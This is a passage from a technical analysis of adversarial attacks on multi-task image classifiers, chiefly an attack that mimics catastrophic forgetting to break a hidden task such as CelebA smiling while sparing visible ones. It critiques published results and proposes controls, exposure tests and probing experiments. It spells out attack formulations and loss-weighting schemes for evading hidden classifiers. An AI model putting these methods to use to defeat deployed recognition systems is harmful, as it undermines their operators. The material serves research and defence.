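One possible explanation is memorisation. The attacker used the same 10% of the data to fine-tune B′ and to make the adversarial examples, and the paper mentions no further split. A network that trains for long enough on a small set of photographs can memorise their labels, including the wrong ones. B′(x) would then contain the memorised answer for x, and the attack would copy it into the original backbone's features. The best evidence for this is the plain CF attack, which brought visible accuracy to 99.98% or higher for every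 hidden task with non-linear heads on CelebA. Its search uses no labels, so the label information could only have come from fine-tuning.

The other is the penalty in CF delta, which uses the photograph's true visible labels. Minimising the visible loss is PGD in reverse, and it works extremely well. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, altered test images within the same budget of 8 to make a ResNet-18 classify them correctly, which raised its accuracy from 94.4% to 100%. The same method raised the accuracy of a network trained on mostly random labels from 9.8% to 100%, so the score reflected the labels used in the search and hardly anything about the model.

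A similar penalty can improve visible tasks without any forgetting step. *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks a task whose head and labels the attacker has, and penalises harm to the other tasks. In one test on indoor scenes, the attack targeted depth estimation, and the segmentation score rose from 46.56 to 52.83.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. A visitor at the face-recognition gate knows their own identity, so they can legitimately use the true label in the penalty. But the camera takes a new photograph that B′ has never seen, so they can't rely on memorisation. On new photographs, the plain CF attack's visible accuracy may be much lower than the published figures.

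### What accuracy below 50% means

If the smiling head had lost all information about smiling, its accuracy would have been about 50%. After CF delta, its accuracy was 30.59%, or 11.39% with non-linear heads. For accuracy to be this low, the head's predictions must still depend on whether the face is smiling, but tend to be the opposite of the correct answer.

The threshold is 50% only for attributes whose labels are evenly split between "yes" and "no". A head whose answers don't depend on the photograph can score anywhere between the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels, depending on how often it gives each answer. In the duplicates that Wu and colleagues counted, the lower end of this range is about 50% for smiling, 48% for lipstick, 44% for male, 34% for wavy hair and 25% for black hair. CF delta's scores are below it for the first four. Its score for black hair, 41.66%,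 is inside the range, so it could come from a head that had become useless and answered "yes" too often.

Forgetting alone wouldn't reverse the head's answers. If fine-tuning shrinks positive and negative smiling scores towards zero, an attack that copies this effect exactly can at most reduce the head to chance. An attack that overshoots, with a large enough β, would push the scores past zero and reverse the answers for both smiling and unsmiling faces. The measurements are consistent with this, since the plain CF attack never took a CelebA attribute clearly below its guessing range. Its best result, 49.17% on smiling, is almost exactly chance.

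The large drops in the table therefore come from forgetting plus a good deal of extrapolation. They may be too large for someone protecting their privacy, because an accuracy of 50% would reveal less. If the gate's operator worked out that the hidden head's answers were reversed, the operator could flip them and be right 69% of the time, or 89% with non-linear heads.

### Was it forgetting?

There is some evidence that forgetting caused the damage. Zhe and colleagues fine-tuned the CelebA model five times, leaving out a different attribute each time, and plotted the old linear heads' scores before and after. The scores for photographs with and without the omitted attribute moved towards zero and overlapped more, while the scores for the other attributes changed little. The shift was larger for smiling than for lipstick, and the plain CF attack also did far more damage to smiling. We'd expect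 this if the attack copies forgetting, although five attributes are too few to establish a pattern.

Work on continual learning also makes the idea plausible. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, compared the weight changes caused by training on a new task with random weight changes. Nearly 10% of the new-task update lay along the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive. Random changes caused negligible forgetting, averaged over five runs. The new-task update aligned with these sensitive directions even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Fine-tuning therefore changes the weights along an old task's most sensitive directions far more than chance would predict. However, the CF attack copies changes to features, not weights, and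 nobody seems to have made the same comparison for features.

Several controls are missing:

- **A random shift of equal size.** The attacker would replace Δ with a random vector of the same length and keep everything else the same, including β and the penalty. A standard ResNet-18 outputs 512 features, and a linear head responds to only one direction among them, so a random shift should typically change its score by about 4% as much as a perfectly aimed one. But an image can't move its features equally easily in every direction, and the search may drift towards the easy ones whatever the goal is. NRDM is the nearest thing to this control, but it doesn't match the size of the shift and has no penalty.
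- **Fine-tuning with the target task included.** Any fine-tuning on a small dataset moves the features, and β = 20 magnifies whatever movement there is. If a backbone fine-tuned on all five attributes gave a shift that broke smiling just as badly, leaving smiling out could not be the cause.
- **Fresh photographs.** The attacker should fine-tune on one set of images and attack another. This would remove memorisation from the visible results, and it may change the hidden ones too, since B′ could behave differently on photographs it hasn't trained on.
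- **Repeated runs.** The paper gives no spread for any result, nor the number of fine-tuning epochs and search steps behind the main ones.

The two CF delta settings also differ in both β and γ, so the main results can't show which change made the second more damaging. The paper's separate tests on DeepFashion suggest it was β.

The second control matters most for the claim about forgetting, and it requires only one more fine-tuning run on data the researchers already have.

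Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments or tried the CF attack on a newer backbone. Guo and colleagues cite the attack but don't run it, because their tasks and assumptions are different. The closest evidence comes from attacks that don't use forgetting. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) push a photograph's features away from their original values. On a small version of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained backbone, this cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. On CLIP, which matches images with text, classification accuracy without task-specific training fell from 55.95% to 0.03%.

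*VEAttack* (2025) reports similar results for models that answer questions about images and write captions. Attacking the image encoder's features reduced captioning performance by 93.9%, while a cross-task attack aimed at question answering reduced it by 49.4%.

Newer backbones are therefore easy to break without any forgetting. The CF attack would be useful on them only if it could break a hidden task without damaging the visible ones, and neither of these attacks is designed to do that.

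## Why are some tasks more exposed than others?

The plain CF attack reduced one task to chance level and left another unharmed, with the same backbone and pixel budget. The table ranks Zhe and colleagues' eight tasks by how many percentage points of accuracy each lost, with linear heads and white-box access to the visible heads. CF delta again uses β = 20 and γ = 1.

| Hidden task | Possible answers | Clean accuracy | Lost under CF | Lost under CF delta |
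|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 2 | 92.1 | 42.9 | 61.5 |
| Category | 3 | 81.8 | 32.6 | 63.0 |
| Sleeve | 3 | 85.7 | 22.8 | 68.0 |
| Wavy hair | 2 | 81.2 | 11.9 | 57.5 |
| Male | 2 | 97.7 | 8.5 | 60.2 |
| Neckline | 4 | 70.9 | 6.2 | 41.6 |
| Lipstick | 2 | 93.0 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| Black hair | 2 | 88.2 | −0.8 | 46.5 |

Points lost aren't quite comparable between tasks, because blind guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right but only a quarter of the neckline questions. Dividing each loss by the gap between clean accuracy and blind guessing gives 102% for smiling, 67% for category and 11% for lipstick. The order of the eight tasks stays the same.

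CF delta seriously damaged all eight tasks, but it mostly hit the same ones hardest. Although Zhe and colleagues don't compare the two rankings, their published accuracies give a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. With only eight tasks, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong a few times in a hundred. The difference between faces and clothes doesn't explain the correlation, since the five face attributes alone give 0.9.

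With linear heads, CF delta seems to amplify forgetting but still depend on it. This makes sense because a linear head's score changes in proportion to β, so a score that barely changes at β = 1 also changes slowly after that. Non-linear heads don't have this constraint, and with them the correlation falls to 0.26. For example, with non-linear heads, Lipstick lost the least of the eight tasks under plain CF (2.8 points) but the second most under CF delta (71.3). With linear heads and black-box access, the correlation is 0.67.

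The plain CF ranking is only partly stable across the three settings. Smiling always lost the most, and lipstick was always last or second to last. But black hair moved from last place to fifth with black-box access, and to second with non-linear heads.

### Shrinking scores

The heads' scores may help explain these differences. In Zhe and colleagues' plots, the scores for an attribute left out of fine-tuning moved towards zero, but lipstick's moved less than smiling's. This movement lowers accuracy only when scores cross the boundary, so a head whose scores start closer to it can lose more accuracy from the same proportional shift. Suppose one head's scores form bell curves centred on +6 and −6, with a standard deviation of 2, and another's are centred on +3 and −3 with the same spread. If fine-tuning halves the centres and leaves the spread unchanged, the first head's accuracy drops from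 99.9% to 93%, and the second's from 93% to 77%.

A task can therefore look safe either because its features hardly move or because its head started with a wide margin. The plots have no summary numbers, so we can't use them to tell these causes apart. But margin alone probably doesn't explain why the lipstick head lost less accuracy than the male head, because the male head was more accurate at the start.

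### Task similarity

Most research on why fine-tuning moves one task's features more than another's looks at how similar the old and new tasks are. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) reported that the layers nearest the output change most and that forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar. Later researchers keep returning to both findings.

The finding about layers comes from training several standard image networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate head for each set. The early layers hardly changed during the second task. Resetting the last layers to their earlier values restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the first layers helped far less. (In a small test on a vision transformer, Masip and colleagues found that earlier layers gave old patterns more room as training went on, which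 doesn't fit with early layers staying unchanged.) The heads of a shared-backbone model are all exposed to changes in the last layers because they take the last layer's output as input. But they all receive the same vector, so depth alone can't explain why the smiling task suffers more than the lipstick task.

Ramasesh and colleagues found that a network trained to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot more when its next task was about animals than when it was about other objects. But when a network was first trained on two animals and two objects together, the new task did more harm to the classes that resembled it. Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. The first network's training hadn't required it to represent animals and objects differently, so its representations of them were still fairly similar. The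 second network had learned the difference, so the classes unlike the new task were represented differently enough to be less affected. When the researchers gradually blended a new task into an old one, forgetting was greatest at intermediate blends.

They also give a simple model of this, in which the features g stay frozen and only the final layer learns. One step on the new data changes the output f for an old input x by

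Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′), with Θ(x, x′) = Σ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′),

where the first sum runs over the new training inputs x′, and the second over the features. Θ measures how much two inputs overlap in feature space. If old and new inputs share no features, Θ is zero and the old outputs can't change. If the new task is identical to the old one, the outputs change but only get better. Forgetting requires inputs that overlap and answers that differ.

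The CF attacker trains the backbone and freezes the heads, the reverse of what this model assumes. A more basic mismatch is that the old and new tasks in these experiments use different images, while a face classifier uses the same photograph for every task. A hidden task therefore can't be protected by having different inputs. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in robots that rehearsed old tasks while learning new ones. The robots retained most tasks, and a few pairs of tasks caused most of the forgetting. The paper's hypothesis for one such pair is that the scenes and instructions looked alike but called for opposite movements at some points.

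The amount of spare capacity matters as well. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked this out exactly for linear regression. Their second task has the same labels as the first, but a random rotation scrambles a share t of the input dimensions. At t = 0 the tasks are identical, and at t = 1 they are as different as the set-up allows. Up to a scaling factor, the worst-case expected forgetting is

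- t²(1 − t)² when the model has far more parameters than the data need, which peaks at t = 0.5 and returns to zero at t = 1;
- 2t when it has only just enough, so the most dissimilar tasks do the most damage.

Suppose each task occupies a single direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so learning along one has little effect on the other. In two dimensions, they are typically about 45° apart, so learning one task can interfere with the other because their directions overlap but don't align.

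Small networks behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Goldfarb and colleagues created a second task by shuffling the pixels in a central square of handwritten-digit images, which were 28 pixels wide. A network with 400 units per layer forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide. With 20 units per layer, fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. Ramasesh and colleagues, however, found that network width hardly affected forgetting, even when they varied it enough to change the number of parameters about tenfold.

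Other results show no peak at intermediate similarity. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily as the last task shared fewer classes with the first. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents to find short routes through graphs, then retrained them on altered graphs. Similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. On the two smaller graph sizes, average forgetting was high for both the most similar and the most different tasks, the reverse of the expected pattern. Graham's results are weak evidence about backbones because the agents stored their knowledge in a table, with no neural network. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in route length, so improvements counted as forgetting.

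Overall similarity is probably too coarse to explain the ranking of the eight tasks. It seems more useful to ask which of a task's features the remaining tasks still need. In the simplified model of Masip and colleagues, a feature is at risk if it stays active in the new data but doesn't help with any of the new tasks, because nothing in the loss preserves it. They simulated this by making every feature active in every task but useful to only one. This setup produced more forgetting than giving each task its own features. A face classifier is close to this case. When the attacker fine-tunes on hair and lipstick, the photographs still show curved mouths, but an output head that classifies hair has little use for the curve.

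### Lipstick and gender

This may explain lipstick's position in the ranking. In CelebA, mostly women wear lipstick, so the features that reveal gender also help predict lipstick. When lipstick is the hidden task, male is still a visible task, and fine-tuning keeps the gender features working. Nobody has tested this directly, but some existing measurements are relevant.

The CelebA labels are consistent with this explanation. Across all 202,599 images, Park and He (2026) found a correlation of −0.789 between lipstick and male in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. Smiling correlates closely with high cheekbones (0.683), which wasn't one of the tasks. Classifiers trained on these labels show a similar pattern. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) measured how changing one CelebA classifier's output affects the outputs of others. Changing "male" moved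 lipstick by −0.39 and smiling by only −0.02, while changing smiling moved neither male nor lipstick.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mapped the parts of the face that classifiers rely on for different attributes. They scored how much each attribute's map overlapped with the map for male, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lipstick scored highest, at 0.94, because its classifier used the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. A high score shows only that two classifiers rely on the same parts of the face. Eyeglasses scored 0.86, but Serianni and colleagues concluded that the eyeglasses classifier was using different features in the same region.

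The correlation also allows a rough numerical check. If two yes/no labels are each split about evenly, a correlation of −0.789 means they disagree on about 89% of photographs. A lipstick head that had lost all information about lips but could still distinguish men from women would be right about 89% of the time. So would a male head that could only detect lipstick. For the other three attributes, the estimated accuracy is the share of the most common label in the duplicate faces that Wu and colleagues counted. The next table compares these estimates with the accuracy after the plain CF attack.

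| Hidden attribute | Clean | Estimate without its own features | Linear, white-box | Linear, black-box | Non-linear, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.1 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 61.2 |
| Wavy hair | 81.2 | 66 | 69.3 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| Black hair | 88.2 | 75 | 89.0 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Male | 97.7 | 89 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| Lipstick | 93.0 | 89 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

Thirteen of the fifteen results are within about three points of the estimate. If this isn't a coincidence, the attack removes most of the accuracy that the visible tasks don't supply, and the lipstick task is much less robust than it looks. Its head was only about four points more accurate than predicting from gender alone, and it lost between three and five points. Wavy hair's loss of 12 points would likewise be most of its 15-point lead over always predicting the most common label.

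Black hair lost nothing in the main setting, though the hypothesis predicts that it should be fully exposed. Its attention map overlapped least with the one for male (0.63), and Park and He found it only weakly correlated with the other attributes in its cluster. In the other two settings it fell as expected, but to exactly 72.84% both times, although the experiments were separate and used different heads. The paper may contain a copying error, in which case at least one of the two results that fit the hypothesis is wrong.

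Zhe and colleagues could test the explanation without training anything new. If the lipstick head is relying on gender after the attack, its mistakes should be concentrated among women without lipstick and the few men labelled as wearing it. A stronger test would be to train the model without the male task and attack lipstick again, which should then lose far more than five points.

If the hypothesis holds, a task's exposure depends on which other tasks the attacker can fine-tune on. Hiding lipstick and male together should expose both. The visitor at the face-recognition gate could struggle to break a secret gender estimate, because features that reveal gender probably help to identify people too, and fine-tuning on identification would then preserve them.

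### Measuring exposure before release

A model's owner can measure forgetting directly, because the owner has every head and every label. Zhe and colleagues don't report how accurate the fine-tuned backbone itself was on the omitted task, so their ranking describes the attack's results and only indirectly the forgetting behind them. The owner could fill this gap with one fine-tuning run per task:

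1. Copy the model, freeze all the heads, and fine-tune the backbone on every task except one.
2. Run the old head for the omitted task on photographs that played no part in either round of training, and record how much accuracy it has lost.
3. Feed the heads the original features plus β times the feature shift, for values of β from 1 to about 20, and record the accuracy of every task at each step.
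4. Start again from the original model with the next task left out.

The third step matters because of the shrinking scores. A task that loses two points at β = 1 may collapse at β = 5, and this step reveals that without running an attack on pixels. The step also works for non-linear heads, where the loss at β = 1 is a poor guide. The owner should also repeat each run with different random seeds and different amounts of fine-tuning, since an attacker can choose how long to train.

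Comparing gradients may identify the most exposed tasks with less computation. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* took the test questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training and ranked them by the strength of the conflict. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the third with the strongest conflict contained 137 forgotten questions, while the third with the weakest contained 4. A model's owner could similarly compare each task's gradient with the combined gradient of the other tasks. It is unknown whether this works as well for facial attributes.

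Leaving out one task at a time can underestimate the risk to correlated tasks, because fine-tuning on one helps preserve the other. If a model has both lipstick and male as tasks, each will look fairly safe as long as the other stays in the fine-tuning data. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five tasks allow 30 ways to hide some and show the rest, but the owner can at least leave out closely correlated tasks together.

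A small loss in this test also doesn't prove safety, because the test doesn't cover attacks that distort the backbone's features without using forgetting. Those attacks did serious damage to all eight tasks. A large loss doesn't mean that an attack will succeed either, since the altered photograph still has to reach those features within the pixel budget. The owner needs to run the CF delta attack itself to find out whether it succeeds.

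The test is least useful to people who publish a backbone for others to build on, because they can't leave out a task that doesn't exist yet. Developers who later attach their own heads would have to run the test themselves.

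## Is a forgotten task erased, or can its head no longer read it?

The leave-one-out test measures how badly an old head does on shifted features, but not whether those features still distinguish smiling faces from unsmiling ones. If they do, a new classifier trained on the same features could give the right answer, and the owner could repair some of the damage. But this would be bad for a visitor hiding from a secret classifier, because anyone who stored the feature vectors could read them later with a better head.

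In published experiments, a lot of the information survives fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have checked whether it also survives the CF attack.

### A head can fail without any loss of information

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. If someone shuffles the order of the features, every head fails, although the backbone has lost no information. The smiling head has weights (2, −1), so it gives the smiling face with features (1.0, 0.4) a score of 1.6. Swapping the two features lowers the score to −0.2, so the old head outputs "no". A new head with weights (−1, 2) would bring the score back to 1.6.

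They therefore measure forgetting with a linear probe, a new linear classifier that they train on the frozen backbone's features with the old task's labels. If P(B) is the test accuracy of the best such classifier on backbone B, then

representation forgetting = P(B) − P(B′),

where B′ is the backbone after further training. The old head plays no part in this measure.

Forgetting looks much worse when measured with the old head than with the probe. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. The old head's accuracy on the first five classes fell from 85% to 63.6%, but the probe's fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. About three quarters of the head's loss therefore came from a mismatch between the head and the new features. In the same set-up, Ramasesh and colleagues had found that the last block's old and new features had a similarity of only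 0.22, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. A large shift in features is therefore weak evidence that information is gone.

After ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the old head's accuracy on the first task had dropped from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide barely changed the old head's accuracy (21.2%) but raised the probe's to 70.5%. This may be why Ramasesh and colleagues saw so little effect of width on forgetting.

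Probes also show real losses, though, including in large pretrained backbones. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) tried six ways of fine-tuning CLIP in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. When they fine-tuned it on satellite images, probe accuracy fell on almost every other dataset they checked.

### Translating new features back into old ones

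Suppose the old features are a linear function of the new ones, so that B(x) = A B′(x) for some matrix A. The old head's score is then

w · B(x) = w · A B′(x) = (Aᵀw) · B′(x),

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. A new head with weights Aᵀw would reproduce every old answer from the new features. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, use this argument to design a training method that keeps such a matrix available.

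Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested how close training comes to this ideal. They used a ResNet-18, the same kind of backbone as in the CF experiments, and three sequences of tasks: CIFAR-10 in two halves, 40 classes of tiny-ImageNet (another set of small photographs) in two halves, and tiny-ImageNet in ten tasks of 20 classes. After each new task, they used the old task's training images to fit a linear map from the new backbone's features to the old backbone's, then applied the map to test images.

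They also wanted to know which information came back. For this they trained a sparse autoencoder on the old features. This is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recurring visual pattern, such as furry animals or red objects, so Filus and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for a concept. They then sorted the concepts that had been active for the old task:

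- Retained concepts were still active in the new features.
- Recovered concepts had disappeared but came back after the linear map.
- Decodable concepts did not come back, but a separate classifier could predict them from the new features.
- Lost concepts failed both tests.

On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning cut the old head's accuracy from 93.3% to 66.9%, and many concepts seemed to disappear. The linear map brought back a large share of them and restored most of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the old features. A simple non-linear map did no better, and no concept counted as lost.

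The result depended on how the model had learned the new task. With Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting, which trains a model to keep its old outputs, the damage was almost completely reversible. With plain fine-tuning, which the CF attacker uses, recovery was incomplete and got slightly worse as tasks accumulated. Gu and colleagues offer a likely reason. They found that plain fine-tuning left the features with very little variation along the directions that mattered for old classes. A new head can amplify the variation that remains, but it also amplifies the noise in those directions.

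The finding that no concept was lost is weaker than it sounds, because a concept counted as lost only if the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was exactly zero. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a concept with a very low score may be almost unusable. Their concepts are also unlabeled patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attribute like smiling would survive.

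### How much should a probe recover?

A high probe score doesn't prove that the backbone has kept something it learned. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows that any sufficiently rich set of features allows a linear readout, even if the features are random. In tests that included CelebA, pretrained backbones had more structure than a random baseline, but a probe score alone couldn't have shown this.

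Research on machine unlearning has a better baseline, a model never trained on the data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to make a ResNet-18 unlearn one class of CIFAR-10. They then froze each backbone and trained a new linear layer on all ten classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives percent accuracy on that class.

| Model | Its own output | New linear probe |
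|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 |

Features learned from the other nine classes were enough for 45.1%, so only accuracy above that level suggests a leftover from the original training. By this standard SCRUB erased the class about as well as retraining did, while the other three methods in the table mostly hid it. (Yong and colleagues seem to have scored the probes on images they had also trained them on, which could raise all the figures a little.)

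The leftover information also made relearning faster. When Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five images of the forgotten class, SSD models recovered 90% accuracy on it within 25 to 35 epochs. Retrained models needed 44 to 48 epochs, and three of the ten never reached 90%.

### Losing the behaviour first

Whether information is hidden or erased may depend on how long a model is fine-tuned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that followed only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those rules in earlier text and use them to predict what came next.

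The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate η. The behaviour disappeared after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while the representations deteriorated after a number proportional to 1/η². We'd expect this if updates in a consistent direction cause the first change and accumulated noise causes the second. After t steps of size η, a parameter has moved by ηt if the steps were all in the same direction, but typically by only η√t if their directions were random.

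Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English. Its written French deteriorated before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. When they reintroduced French before step 100, the model recovered it immediately.

A CF attacker chooses how long to fine-tune, so the smiling task might still be readable after a short run but not after a long one. However, the fast stage may have no equivalent in the face classifier. Training on English text pushes a model away from writing French, whereas hair and lipstick labels contain no signal about what the smiling head should output. The attacker also keeps the heads frozen.

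### From changed weights to changed photographs

All these studies test fine-tuned models on ordinary inputs, whereas the CF attack changes only the photograph. If the attack reproduced B′(x) exactly, this difference wouldn't matter, because a probe that could read smiling from B′(x) would read it equally well from B(x + δ).

In practice, B(x + δ) only approximately matches B′(x), and small errors may matter a lot. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the smiling direction to a tenth of its former size. A probe can compensate with weights ten times as large, but these also magnify any mismatch by ten. Information that is readable after fine-tuning could therefore be unreadable after the attack. However, if the search stops well short of B′(x), B(x + δ) may keep more of the original information than B′(x) does.

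CF delta is further from the recovery experiments, because its goal, B(x) + βΔ, lies beyond anything that fine-tuning produced. If fine-tuning shrinks a direction by a share r, overshooting multiplies the original value by 1 − βr. With β = 20:

- A direction that shrank by 2% keeps 60% of its original value.
- A direction that shrank by 5% ends up at zero, so the attack erases information that fine-tuning had barely touched.
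- A direction that shrank by 50% ends up at −9 times its original value. The information is still there, but the old head reads it backwards.

Real feature shifts are more complicated than uniform shrinking, and the pixel budget may make these goals unachievable. Still, overshooting should erase a direction only when r is close to 1/β.

In Zhe and colleagues' results, the smiling head was wrong far more often than right under CF delta, which looks like reversal. A new head of the same kind, trained on attacked photographs, should do at least as well as the old one with its answers flipped. So the attack did not erase the information about smiling from the features.

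The gate's operator would have to know which photographs someone had attacked, because the flipped linear head would be wrong on 92% of ordinary photographs. There may be no single head that works for both kinds. If the backbone stored smiling in only one feature, an attacked unsmiling face could have the same value as an ordinary smiling face, and no head could classify both correctly. But a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, and some of the others may differ between the two faces.

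Experiments on other attacks suggest that the original content is easier to recover from a model's features when the attacker targeted only the output. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, reconstructed images from the internal features of attacked photographs. After ordinary PGD, the reconstruction closely resembled one from the clean photograph, but after their attack, which disrupts features at every layer, most of the original content was gone. With a perturbation budget of 8, their attack also moved the final features of a large ResNet further, to a cosine distance of 0.81 from the clean ones, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for three versions of PGD. The CF attack falls between these cases because it targets features, but only the final vector, and it aims for a point where the visible heads still work.

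Earlier layers may therefore be a better place for a second reading. *FACM* (2022) reports that, during an attack, intermediate layers keep useful features of the original class, and it adds classifiers to those layers to correct the final answer. The CF search puts no direct constraint on these layers, but nobody has tested whether they keep the hidden task's information.

An attack and fine-tuning may change the features in different ways even when they cause the same wrong answer. *Line of Sight* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to examine attacks on a vision-language model. The attacks usually changed hundreds of autoencoder features, and the ones that changed most looked random, with no clear connection to the new answer. These attacks had no target in feature space, so the CF attack may change features less randomly, but we can't safely assume that.

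### The missing experiment

Zhe and colleagues plotted only the old heads' scores, so their results can't show what information a new head could recover from the backbone. Training a new head, or probe, on the backbone's features for attacked photographs would test this. Smiling is the best task for the experiment, because a lipstick probe could score well just by detecting gender.

1. Use separate photographs to train the model, fine-tune the attacker's copy, train the probes and test them.
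2. Compute B(x), B′(x), and B(x + δ) for both the CF and the CF delta attack.
3. Train a new smiling probe on each of these four kinds of feature vector, and test it on the same kind from new photographs.
4. Train another probe on a mixture of clean and attacked photographs. Test it on both, using attacks based on a fine-tuning run that played no part in its training.

The baseline should be a probe on a backbone trained from scratch without the smiling task. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with shuffled labels, similar to a control in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), to measure how much a probe can fit when there is nothing to learn. They should try a small non-linear probe too, because information can be present even if a linear classifier can't read it, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

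If the probes do no better than the baseline on B′(x), fine-tuning has erased what the backbone learned about smiling, or at least left nothing these probes can detect. If they do well on B′(x) but poorly on attacked photographs, the search over pixels destroys information that forgetting leaves intact. If they do well on both but the mixed probe fails, the information survives, but the owner can use it only after identifying the attacked photographs. If the mixed probe works too, a second head could undo the attack, at least until attackers target that head as well.

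## What must the attacker know about the model?

Whether attackers can target a second head, or any head, depends on what they know about the model. The table lists the main attacks by how much knowledge they require, from most to least.

| What the attacker has | What they can do | Can they spare the visible tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| The backbone, every head, and labels for every task | Raise the target's loss directly and hold the other losses down | Yes |
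| The backbone and labels for the target, but not its head | Train a substitute head and attack that | Yes, if they also have the visible heads and labels |
| The backbone and the visible tasks | Copy forgetting (the CF attack) | Mostly |
| The backbone alone | Push the features away from their original values | No |
| Some images, but not the backbone | Attack a different model and hope the alterations transfer | No |

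The CF attack suits an attacker who can read the backbone's parameters but has nothing from the target task. The attack doesn't work as designed without them. An attacker who knows more can use more direct attacks.

### The attacker has everything

With the target's head and labels, an attacker has no need of forgetting, because the gradient of the target's loss already points in a damaging direction. The hard part is sparing the other tasks. Guo and colleagues write the problem as

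maximise L_target(x + δ, y_target), subject to L_i(x + δ, y_i) ≤ L_i(x, y_i) for every other task i,

with δ inside the perturbation budget. This is stricter than necessary for an attacker who only wants to avoid notice. The loss on hair could rise a little without changing the answer, and the constraint forbids even that.

PGD can't enforce such a constraint by itself, so the attack instead maximises a weighted sum of the losses, Σ w_i L_i(x + δ, y_i). The target's weight is positive and the others are negative, so the sum increases when the target's loss rises or the other losses fall. The penalty in CF delta works similarly but uses a single weight γ for all the visible tasks. Negative weights that are too small in magnitude let the attack harm the other tasks, while weights that are too large make the search use up the perturbation budget on improving those tasks, which reduces the damage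 to the target.

Guo and colleagues first set the weights by hand, strengthening a task's weight whenever its performance fell below the clean level and then running the attack again. Their automatic version adjusts the weights during the search. After each PGD step, the weight of every non-target task changes according to

w_i ← w_i − λ_i ( L_i(x + δ, y_i) − L_i(x, y_i) ),

where λ_i sets how fast the weight moves. Suppose the hair task has a weight of −1, λ is 2, and the attack has raised the hair loss from 0.5 to 0.7. The new weight is −1.4, so the next step protects hair more. If the loss then drops to 0.4, the weight goes back to −1.2, and the algorithm also shrinks λ so that the weight settles down. All this adds very little to the cost of PGD. One possible weakness is that λ never grows again, so a task that starts to suffer late in the search may get help too slowly.

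The main test used NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, and a model with three tasks: segmentation (labelling each pixel with its object type), depth estimation, and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). The next table shows the attack on segmentation with a budget of 8/255 (ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale).

| | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Surface normal error (lower is better) |
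|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Attack without protection for the other tasks | 10.11 | 78.36 | 36.23 |
| Attack with automatic weights | 12.32 | 39.56 | 23.21 |

Sparing the other two tasks reduced the attack's damage by only about two points out of 36. The reduction was slightly larger for attacks on depth and surface normals, which added about 8% and 11% less error than they did without sparing the other tasks.

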